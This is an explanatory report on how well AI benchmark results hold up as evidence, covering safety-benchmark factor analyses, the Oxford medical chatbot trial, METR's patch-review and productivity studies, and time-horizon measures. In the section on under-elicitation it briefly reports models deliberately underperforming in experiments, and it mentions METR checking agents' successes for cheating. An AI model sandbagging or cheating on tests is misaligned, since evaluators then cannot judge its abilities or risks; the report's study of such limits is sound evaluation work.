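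WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Ai2 counts failing to supply that knowledge as safe. A model can therefore look safe because it is ignorant, which explains the −0.89. An evaluator may want to know about this ignorance when judging a model's potential for misuse, but it is little evidence of whether the model would choose to help a criminal.

The question-level results also show that some benchmarks combine items that measure different things, which an average score hides. HarmBench's requests for phishing emails and similar material correlate with the safety factor, but its requests for copyrighted song lyrics correlate with it much less. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 items are harmless requests that a model should accept, and these correlate with general reasoning.

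Ai2 checked BenchMIRT by using it to predict answers left out of the analysis, and 79% of the predictions were right. Predictions that assumed a model does about as well on every question as on the whole benchmark were right 70% of the time. But the plain average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on held-back questions. All the models dated from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

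The factors also depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis, as Ai2 acknowledges. Ai2 had one dimension of safety, but in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and sensitivity to harm in context. They estimated one ability per benchmark before looking for factors among those abilities, and they acknowledge in an appendix that this could distort the factors if an item about harm also rewarded truthfulness.

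### When the factor is just size

Larger language models tend to be better at almost everything, which can produce a factor that looks like an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis by one of the researchers behind the review of 445 papers, criticises two existing ways of inferring abilities from scores.

Social scientists use factor models, which assume that hidden abilities produce benchmark scores, with some measurement error. Factor models ignore the size of the AI models being tested, so the main "ability" they extract is often little more than an AI model's number of parameters. Computer scientists compress many scores into a few numbers and relate these to performance through scaling laws, which predict how AI models improve as they grow. This method ignores measurement error, so the numbers fit the quirks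 of the benchmarks used and are hard to interpret.

Kearns combined the two in a "structured capabilities" model, in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some error in each score. He tested it on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores. It fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalise needless complexity, and it removed the dominant factor that stood in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the analysis more accurately than the scaling-law method.

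Two tests can correlate strongly mainly because scores on both rise with model size. Suppose a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate 0.85 with each other, and each correlates 0.90 with size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the tests would be only (0.85 − 0.90²) ÷ (1 − 0.90²), or about 0.21.

Desai and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not adjust for general ability. Their results did not separate reasoning from knowledge, but this doesn't show that the two are one ability, because both may simply improve as models get larger. Ai2's general reasoning factor could likewise be partly a measure of model size. This makes it less certain that BBQ measures reasoning in particular, but it doesn't make BBQ a better measure of bias, because a score that rises with model size is no more specific to prejudice than one that rises with reasoning.

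### Is a factor a real ability?

The objection that Borsboom and colleagues raised against correlations applies to factors too: an analysis of scores can't establish that a factor exists as an ability inside the model. The Stanford textbook explains why with four tests, two of one kind and two of another. Suppose the tests in each pair correlate 0.64 with each other and 0.32 with the tests in the other pair. Two quite different accounts would produce exactly these figures:

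- There are two related abilities, which correlate 0.5. Each test correlates 0.8 with its own ability, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 within a pair and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 between pairs.
- There is one general ability behind all four tests, plus a separate skill for each pair. Each test correlates about 0.57 with the general ability and 0.57 with its pair's skill, which gives 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 within a pair and 0.32 between pairs.

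More data of the same kind would not help anyone choose between them. The factors' names are also a problem. Researchers name a factor by reading its items and judging what they seem to require, usually by thinking of what a person would need to answer them. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, Salaudeen says the traits behind AI models' behaviour may well be very different from human ones. A factor called "reasoning" might then be a mixture of habits that has no human counterpart.

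Much of the practical use of these methods doesn't depend on answering the objection. Ai2's predictions beat the simpler method whether or not "general reasoning" is real. The warning about BBQ also holds, because it requires only that the scores follow something other than the safety tests, even if no one has correctly identified what. But a developer who uses a factor to claim that a model has an ability still needs causal evidence.

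That evidence is easier to seek in AI than in psychology, because researchers can change a model's training and see which scores change. To test the explanation of high BBQ scores, they could train a model to recognise unanswerable questions about something neutral, such as train timetables. If its BBQ accuracy rose while it still favoured men in simulated hiring decisions, they would have good evidence that spotting incomplete questions helps to cause high scores. But training seldom changes only one thing. A model that has learned to look for missing information about trains may also become slower to judge people, and its BBQ score would then have risen partly because it had become less biased.

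## Whether test results hold in real use

A benchmark may measure the ability it names and still be a poor guide to what happens when people use the system. Evaluators consider external validity (whether a result holds for other people, tasks and settings), predictive validity (whether scores predict a later outcome) and ecological validity (how closely test conditions resemble conditions of use).

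Suppose a coding system fixes 80% of the bugs in a test built from public Python projects. The result has external validity for a bank's private Java code if the system would fix about 80% of the bugs there too. The test has ecological validity if it gives the system the same kinds of vague bug reports and awkward tools that the bank's programmers have. It has predictive validity if systems that score higher on it later fix more of the bank's bugs.

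How realistic a test looks does not establish how well it predicts real use. Cronbach and Meehl's block-handling test for workers predicts well without looking realistic. In the Oxford trial described below, chats with simulated patients predicted only weakly how real people fared, even though such chats look much more like medical consultations than exam questions do.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the mismatch between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap". More than 100 independent experts contributed to the report, which covers evidence published before December 2025. The report concludes that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be. These tests often overstate usefulness because they leave out much of what makes real tasks difficult.

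The report gives three reasons why test results may not hold in real use: many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure, scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and nobody can foresee all the ways people will use a general-purpose system. As evidence for the second, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so a buyer comparing scores would have missed the difference.

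### What changes between test and use

Test tasks are usually tidier than real ones. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a small set of well-known projects. According to METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the programmers' own fixes in a sample of the benchmark's tasks changed about 17 lines of code on average. In an earlier METR exercise with much harder tasks, the average was over 500 lines.

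The software around an agent also differs between tests and real use. An agent that does well on a clean copy of a website may struggle on the real one. Bengio and colleagues note that a simple pop-up advertisement can make an agent fail the entire task.

Users may leave an important fact out of their question or ignore good advice in the answer. Neither can happen when a benchmark sends a complete question straight to the model.

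In real use, some mistakes also do more harm than others, but most benchmarks count every wrong answer equally. Someone with a cold loses an afternoon if a medical chatbot sends them to hospital, while someone with bleeding in the brain could die if it tells them to lie down.

Conditions of real use keep changing after a test. Developers update their models, users learn what to ask, and standards change. METR warns that open-source projects may come to judge code differently as AI agents write more of it.

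### Chatbots alone and chatbots with patients

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at Oxford to test whether chatbots help people who use them this way.

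Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out (University of Oxford, 2026). Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through up to two scenarios each, imagining they had the symptoms. Three randomly chosen groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group supplied 600 answers.

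| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The transcripts show that knowledge was lost at two points. The first was the conversation itself, where the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, compared with about 95% when tested alone. One cause was incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and the user added more symptoms later in just seven of those. The second loss came when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The conditions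 in their final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, compared with 34.0% for all the conditions the models suggested, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

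*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between what a patient first says and a case that is ready for diagnosis. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A benchmark that gives the model a finished case therefore leaves much of a doctor's work untested.

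The scoring may have somewhat inflated the gap of about 60 points for naming conditions. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap of about 12 points for choice of care doesn't have this problem, because everyone had to pick one option. The participants were also not ill, and someone who is frightened might describe symptoms more carefully than they did, or less carefully.

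Results depend on the users, too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know better than most patients which symptoms to report and which suggestions to dismiss. But the two trials also used different cases, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the users.

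The three models in the Oxford trial are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. Several 2026 studies tested newer models, but on written cases rather than with patients. *CARE-Bench* cites one in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failure rates depend partly on the test's format. In *PSEBench* (2026), a benchmark on sorting reports of patient safety incidents, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both judged the reports accurately, but GPT-5 almost never escalated the ambiguous ones. So newer models can still be accurate on prepared cases but handle uncertain ones poorly.

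### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Open-source projects accept a patch only after a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, has reviewed it. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether AI patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests would also pass that review. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects judged 296 patches written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

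Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

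They rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug, which the automatic tests should have caught.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 items, and found only one item where the tests had rejected a good patch. The sample was small, and OpenAI's audit found unfair tests in more than half of the difficult items it examined. If good patches fail more often than METR estimated, the true gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates is smaller.

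The test conditions also put the AI systems at a disadvantage. Human programmers normally get comments from a reviewer and try again, while the models had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the remaining problems. It presents the result as a warning about how people read the scores, not as evidence of a limit on what the models can do.

### Programmers with and without AI

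An employer needs more from a coding assistant than acceptable code, because checking and correcting the assistant's work takes time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured that time for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects where they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. When allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

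The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified unaided, so a model could get a respectable benchmark score and still slow these developers down.

The result from Becker and colleagues is compatible with AI speeding up other developers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, found that developers who used AI were about 21% faster. The results may differ partly because Becker and colleagues studied people who already knew their projects extremely well and so had less to gain from help.

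METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026:

| | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include an effect of zero. METR (2026) considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the benefit of AI, because it often missed the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more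 common. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but the follow-up trial did not produce a reliable figure to replace it. Surveys are easier to run but not much more reliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI tools made them faster by a median factor of three. METR's staff gave lower estimates of the added value than any other group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

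### When a test understates a system

A low score can come from the way the evaluator ran the test. Poor instructions, missing tools or a tight limit on computation may keep a system from performing as well as it could for a skilled user, a problem known as under-elicitation. Bengio and colleagues point out that many recent models improve when they can use more computing power per answer, so a model's effective ability can rise after training ends. They show one model doing substantially better on AIME and GPQA-Diamond as it uses more computing power.

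Benchmarks that allow only one attempt can also understate how useful a system is to people who can check its work and try again. Suppose a coding agent has a 40% chance of fixing any given bug, and a programmer who can recognise a good fix runs it up to three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one good fix is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Real agents tend to fail repeatedly on some tasks, so retries usually help less than this.

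The same test can overstate an agent's performance in one setting and understate it in another. SWE-bench Verified overstates how many of an agent's first attempts a maintainer would accept, but it may understate how many acceptable patches a company would get if it included its style rules in the instructions and let the agent respond to reviewers' comments.

Under-elicitation most weakens claims that a system *cannot* do something. One success proves that a system can perform a task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong prompt. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it hard to establish with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability. Models have also deliberately underperformed in some experiments, and better prompting might not fix this. An evaluator who wants to rule out an ability has to try hard to bring it out and report how hard they tried.

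### Measuring predictive validity

To find out whether a test predicts performance in use, an evaluator writes down a prediction about a specific outcome based on the scores, then compares it with what happens in use. The prediction has to come first because an evaluator who has already seen the outcomes can easily find some benchmark, or some way of counting, that seems to have predicted them.

Becker and colleagues collected forecasts of how AI would affect the time developers spent on their tasks. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would shorten this time by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, so all three groups were wrong even about the direction. Without the written forecasts, it would have been easy to say afterwards that a slowdown was to be expected.

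A benchmark score can be tested in the same way. Suppose a company tries four customer service systems and records the share of real enquiries that each resolves:

| System | Benchmark score | Resolved in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 80% | 52% |
| D | 90% | 58% |

The benchmark overstates performance by 29 points on average, yet it predicts very well, with a correlation of 0.99. The straight line that best fits these results is:

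Resolved in use = 0.81 × benchmark score − 14.5

For a new system that scores 85%, the company should expect to resolve about 54% of enquiries. It should then check that prediction against actual results, since four systems are too few to rely heavily on the line. A test with a large gap can therefore still be useful if the gap is stable. The gap in METR's maintainer study may not be stable, because scores on the automatic tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance did. This is weak evidence, though, since the standard error was 5.5 points and the difference became much smaller when METR left out GPT-5.

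The Oxford results are more worrying, because the tests there barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. If the simulation had tracked real people closely, the slope between the two sets of success rates would have been about 1, meaning that a scenario with a 10-point higher rate in the simulation also had about a 10-point higher rate among participants. For choosing the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship. Questions from medical licensing exams predicted participants' success no better. For some conditions, models scored above 80% on the exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded on the matching scenario.

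These comparisons use only ten scenarios per model, and the slopes are quite uncertain. Bean and colleagues added the comparisons after registering their trial plan, so they do not test predictions fixed in advance.

A good test can seem less predictive than it is for two reasons. First, companies usually see outcomes only for the systems they bought, which all had high scores, and small differences in scores are hard to relate to differences in outcomes. Second, the outcomes may be noisy. When maintainers reject 32% of patches that their own projects once accepted, no test could predict their decisions perfectly.

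### What laboratory tests can support alone

Few evaluations attempt any of this. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations, as of December 2023, considered how people interact with the system.

Laboratory tests are still worth keeping because an evaluator can change the model and hold everything else constant, which is nearly impossible in a busy hospital. Other evaluators can repeat the test on the same items and compare results. Laboratory tests are also fast. A benchmark can produce a score within days of a model's release, whereas the Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026.

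Cost is a weaker argument, at least against trials that researchers can run online. Paying the 1,298 Oxford participants £2.25 each cost less than £3,000, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone.

Some tests also have to come before real use because failure would be dangerous. Engineers simulate an aircraft before anyone flies it. But Weidinger and colleagues add that monitoring is still needed after release, as with Covid-19 vaccines. Reports to an American database helped reveal cases of heart inflammation, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using such findings to improve the earlier tests. For instance, if monitoring shows that users often misunderstand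 code that works, evaluators could start testing whether the code is easy to read.

A well-made laboratory test can show, without a field study, that one model does better than another on certain tasks under certain conditions, or that a system can do something at all. It can also support a forecast of performance in real use when the test closely reproduces the job, as when a company tries fully automatic invoice-reading software on a random sample of its own recent invoices.

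Laboratory tests can also give enough reason to hold a system back. The models in the Oxford trial chose the wrong level of care in 44% of cases even when given the whole scenario, which was a serious warning before any participant had used them. If the models had chosen correctly every time, researchers would still have needed a trial to learn whether patients made better decisions with their help.

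## Interpretability: what a reader can tell from a result

The result of a laboratory test is interpretable to the degree that its intended reader can tell which claims the test does and doesn't support. Explaining a single output, such as why a bank's software refused a customer a loan, is a different task.

Interpretability depends on the reader. An engineer who sees "87%, pass@5" knows that the system solved 87% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but a hospital manager may well think that the system gets 87% of its work right.

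### What "87%" leaves out

The engineer's and the manager's readings are far apart. If all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, the same 87% implies quite different chances of success on a single attempt:

| What the 87% counts | Chance of success on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Tasks solved on a single attempt | 87% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 34% |
| Tasks solved on all five attempts | 97% |

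The name of the benchmark can be just as ambiguous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. The paper traces the figure to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis measured on the "advanced-math" part of MATH-500, one of a family of MATH benchmarks. A reader who compared it with another model's score on a different MATH benchmark would be comparing scores from two different tests.

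A reader also needs to know the lowest and highest scores that are realistic. The floor is what a system would get with no ability at all, and the ceiling is what a perfect system would get. One way to take both into account is to rescale the score:

Rescaled score = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

On a test with four options per question, guessing yields 25%, so a score of 87% is (87 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 83% of the way from the floor (guessing) to the ceiling (a perfect score). With only two options, the floor is 50% and the same score is 74% of the way up. If the test has four options but 8% of its stored answers are wrong, a perfect system would get only about 92%, and 87% is then 93% of the way up. The right floor is sometimes higher than the score from guessing. In document review, software that rejected every document was right 97% of the time, so the floor was 97%.

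The reader also needs the test settings, such as the system's tools and its limit on computation.

With all this information, a reader knows how the developer arrived at 87%, but may still not know whether 87% is good. Evaluators have tried to give scores meaning by comparing them with other scores, describing what a system at a given level can do, and converting them into a familiar unit.

### Ranks and human baselines

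Suppose a score of 87% ranks a system second out of 40. The buyer learns that only one of the tested systems did better, but not whether it led by a tenth of a point or by ten points. The second-place system might also have ranked lower if the developers of some strong systems had taken part.

One model may also score higher than another by chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on a test of 100 questions. The first model's 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, which includes the second model's score, so the difference may be due to chance unless a question-by-question comparison shows otherwise.

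A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test. It is easier to understand than a rank, but "human level" means little until the reader knows which people were tested. Suppose that on a test of legal research, first-year students average 62%, practising lawyers 85% and specialists 96%. The developer of a system that scores 87% can truthfully say that it beats practising lawyers, even though it falls well short of specialists. GPQA avoids part of this problem by reporting scores for both experts and skilled non-experts.

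How people were tested matters as much as who they were. Lawyers given two minutes per question and no legal database will do worse than they would at work, so a system that outscores them might not outscore lawyers who have their usual time and tools.

Equal scores can also hide different mistakes. If a system and a group of lawyers both score 85%, the lawyers may miss obscure questions while the system misses some easy ones. A law firm that assumed the system makes the same mistakes as lawyers might check the system's work in the wrong places.

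### Describing what a level means

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, has tried to avoid scores altogether. Its *From PISA to AI* argues that hardly anyone outside a small technical group understands benchmark results. The example it gives is OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The OECD thinks nobody really knows which human abilities a model with that score can replicate.

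In June 2025 the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales for abilities such as language, creativity and problem-solving. Each scale has five levels, each with a description of what AI at that level can do. The levels range from problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine (level 1), to every aspect of the human ability (level 5). AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which the best AI performs robustly and reliably.

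The first ratings put large language models at level 3 for language. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, models such as GPT-4o reached this level because they could interpret meaning and handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. They fell short of level 4 partly because they produced made-up information and had little ability to keep learning. On the problem-solving scale, language models were rated level 1, while older systems that follow explicit logical rules were rated level 2.

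A minister can understand these ratings without having heard of MMLU-Pro, and can compare them with the demands of a job. The OECD suggested that AI was most likely to affect jobs made up of level 2 and 3 tasks soon, while jobs that require level 4 abilities, such as working in unknown environments, were fairly safe from the systems of the time. OECD (2026) has since used the indicators to estimate how exposed different occupations are, but warns that actual effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and how employers organise work.

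The descriptions are clear partly because experts did much of the interpreting. A group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists built the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The experts used good tests where they existed, but relied more on judgement for social interaction, creativity and most of the higher levels. A reader can't tell from "level 3" alone how much of the rating came from judgement rather than tests. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the same level can be more impressive on one scale than on another.

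Five levels are also too few to show gradual progress, and the ratings apply to the best AI of a given type, so a buyer can't look up a particular product. Above all, the ratings are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because the OECD settled them in November 2024, before it could assess reasoning models such as o3. It planned the first update for early 2026. The descriptions of the levels, however, may last for many years.

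### Human time as a unit

METR's time horizon expresses performance in hours and minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. A system's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the system would complete half the time. The paper gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and estimated that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

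METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR arrives at such a figure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who take one hour and four hours, that is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half.
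2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, usually with a program to mark the result. Staff check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as follows, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length:

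log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The number α (alpha) is higher for more capable agents, and β (beta) determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α ÷ β.

An invented agent has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6, with time in minutes, so its horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The second column below gives its chances of success on tasks of various lengths. The third gives the chances for a newer agent with twice the horizon and the same β.

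| Human time for the task | Horizon of 2 h 8 min | Horizon of 4 h 16 min |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 78% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 24% | 37% |

The first agent fails a third of the one-hour tasks and completes about a quarter of the eight-hour ones, so its horizon doesn't separate the tasks it can do from those it can't. Someone who wants 80% success can expect it only on tasks of about 26 minutes or less, much shorter than the horizon.

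The table also shows why calling a doubled horizon a doubling of ability is misleading. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good about every seven months. In the table's example, no chance of success doubles. The largest gain is 15 percentage points, and the shortest tasks show hardly any gain.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

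In a two-hour horizon, the two hours are the time a person would need for the task, and they measure its difficulty. METR explicitly rejects the common misreading that a system with this horizon can work alone for two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in 20 or 30 minutes. Running all night without accomplishing anything wouldn't lengthen an agent's horizon.

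A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company needs it for one particular job, the chance of success could therefore be close to 0% or close to 100%.

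The people METR timed were skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were new to the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. A programmer who has maintained the same code for years might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so the horizon overstates how much of that programmer's work the system could do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects more strongly, calling the tasks contrived and the human sample very small and biased.

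The horizon also applies mainly to software work. In a list of limitations published in January, one of the original paper's main authors put horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software (METR, 2026). A system with a five-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of only three to eight minutes in visual computer use.

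According to the same list, people shouldn't delegate every task shorter than the horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't estimate the horizon for 99% success with its current data. Doing so would take roughly 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, marked with almost no errors.

### How exact the hours are

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For the next version, it estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because the best systems were completing most of the tasks and too few long tasks were left to show where they would start to fail.

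METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. With so few long tasks, the estimates also became more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%.

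The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead, and Cotra notes that this is more common for long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with different assumptions and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of five hours could then be anything from about two hours to more than eleven.

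The rate of progress is much more certain than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. This makes sense, because if METR had overestimated every human time by half, every horizon would be too long by half, but the time between doublings would be the same. The trend would be wrong if the errors differed for long tasks, for example because METR had assigned its fastest people to them. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

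Equal steps on the scale may also not be equally hard. The unit works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian find that this holds fairly well overall, but that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In some other sets of tasks, the link may be missing. METR's list includes a coding benchmark on which OpenAI found no relationship between a task's monetary value, which should roughly follow the hours of work involved, and how often a model succeeded.

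On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can mark is therefore weak evidence about work that depends on judgement.

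### What a composite index gains and hides

A single benchmark covers only a few abilities and eventually becomes too easy. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. It uses item response theory, so unlike a plain average, it can adjust for some models having been tested only on hard benchmarks. It can also link an old model to a new one through other models that were tested on some of the same benchmarks as each.

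Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index is harder to interpret than a time horizon because it has no outside unit. Adding 10 points to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of the predictions. So a model with 150 points is not "50% better" than one with 100, just as 15°C is not 50% hotter than 10°C. Readers can use the index to rank models and compare the sizes of the gaps between them if the statistical model fits, but they can't use it to work out what a model can do.

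An index also hides differences between subjects, as a plain average of three invented scores shows:

| | Coding | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| System B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A software company should choose A and a law firm should choose B, but neither could tell this from the average. The tie also depends on the weights. If coding counts double, A leads 80% to 75%.

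An index loses more information when the benchmarks it combines disagree. In Desai and colleagues' data, combining the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks would lose fairly little, but the bias benchmarks often disagreed, so a "bias index" could give a middling score to a model that was excellent on one test and terrible on another. Anyone who publishes an index should also publish the separate scores.

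### What reports leave out

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards to find out how much of the information that readers need is publicly available, and to collect it in one place. They reviewed 52 papers that recommend ways of evaluating AI, and interviewed engineers, evaluators and policy staff. From this they drew up a framework of what a report should contain, arranged by stage:

- design: the purpose of the test, what it is meant to measure, and evidence of validity
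- preparation: scoring rules, baselines, and precautions against contamination
- execution: the settings, the records of each run, and any changes along the way
- later use: who can get the data, and who maintains the benchmark
- publication: how the results appear, and whether others can replicate them

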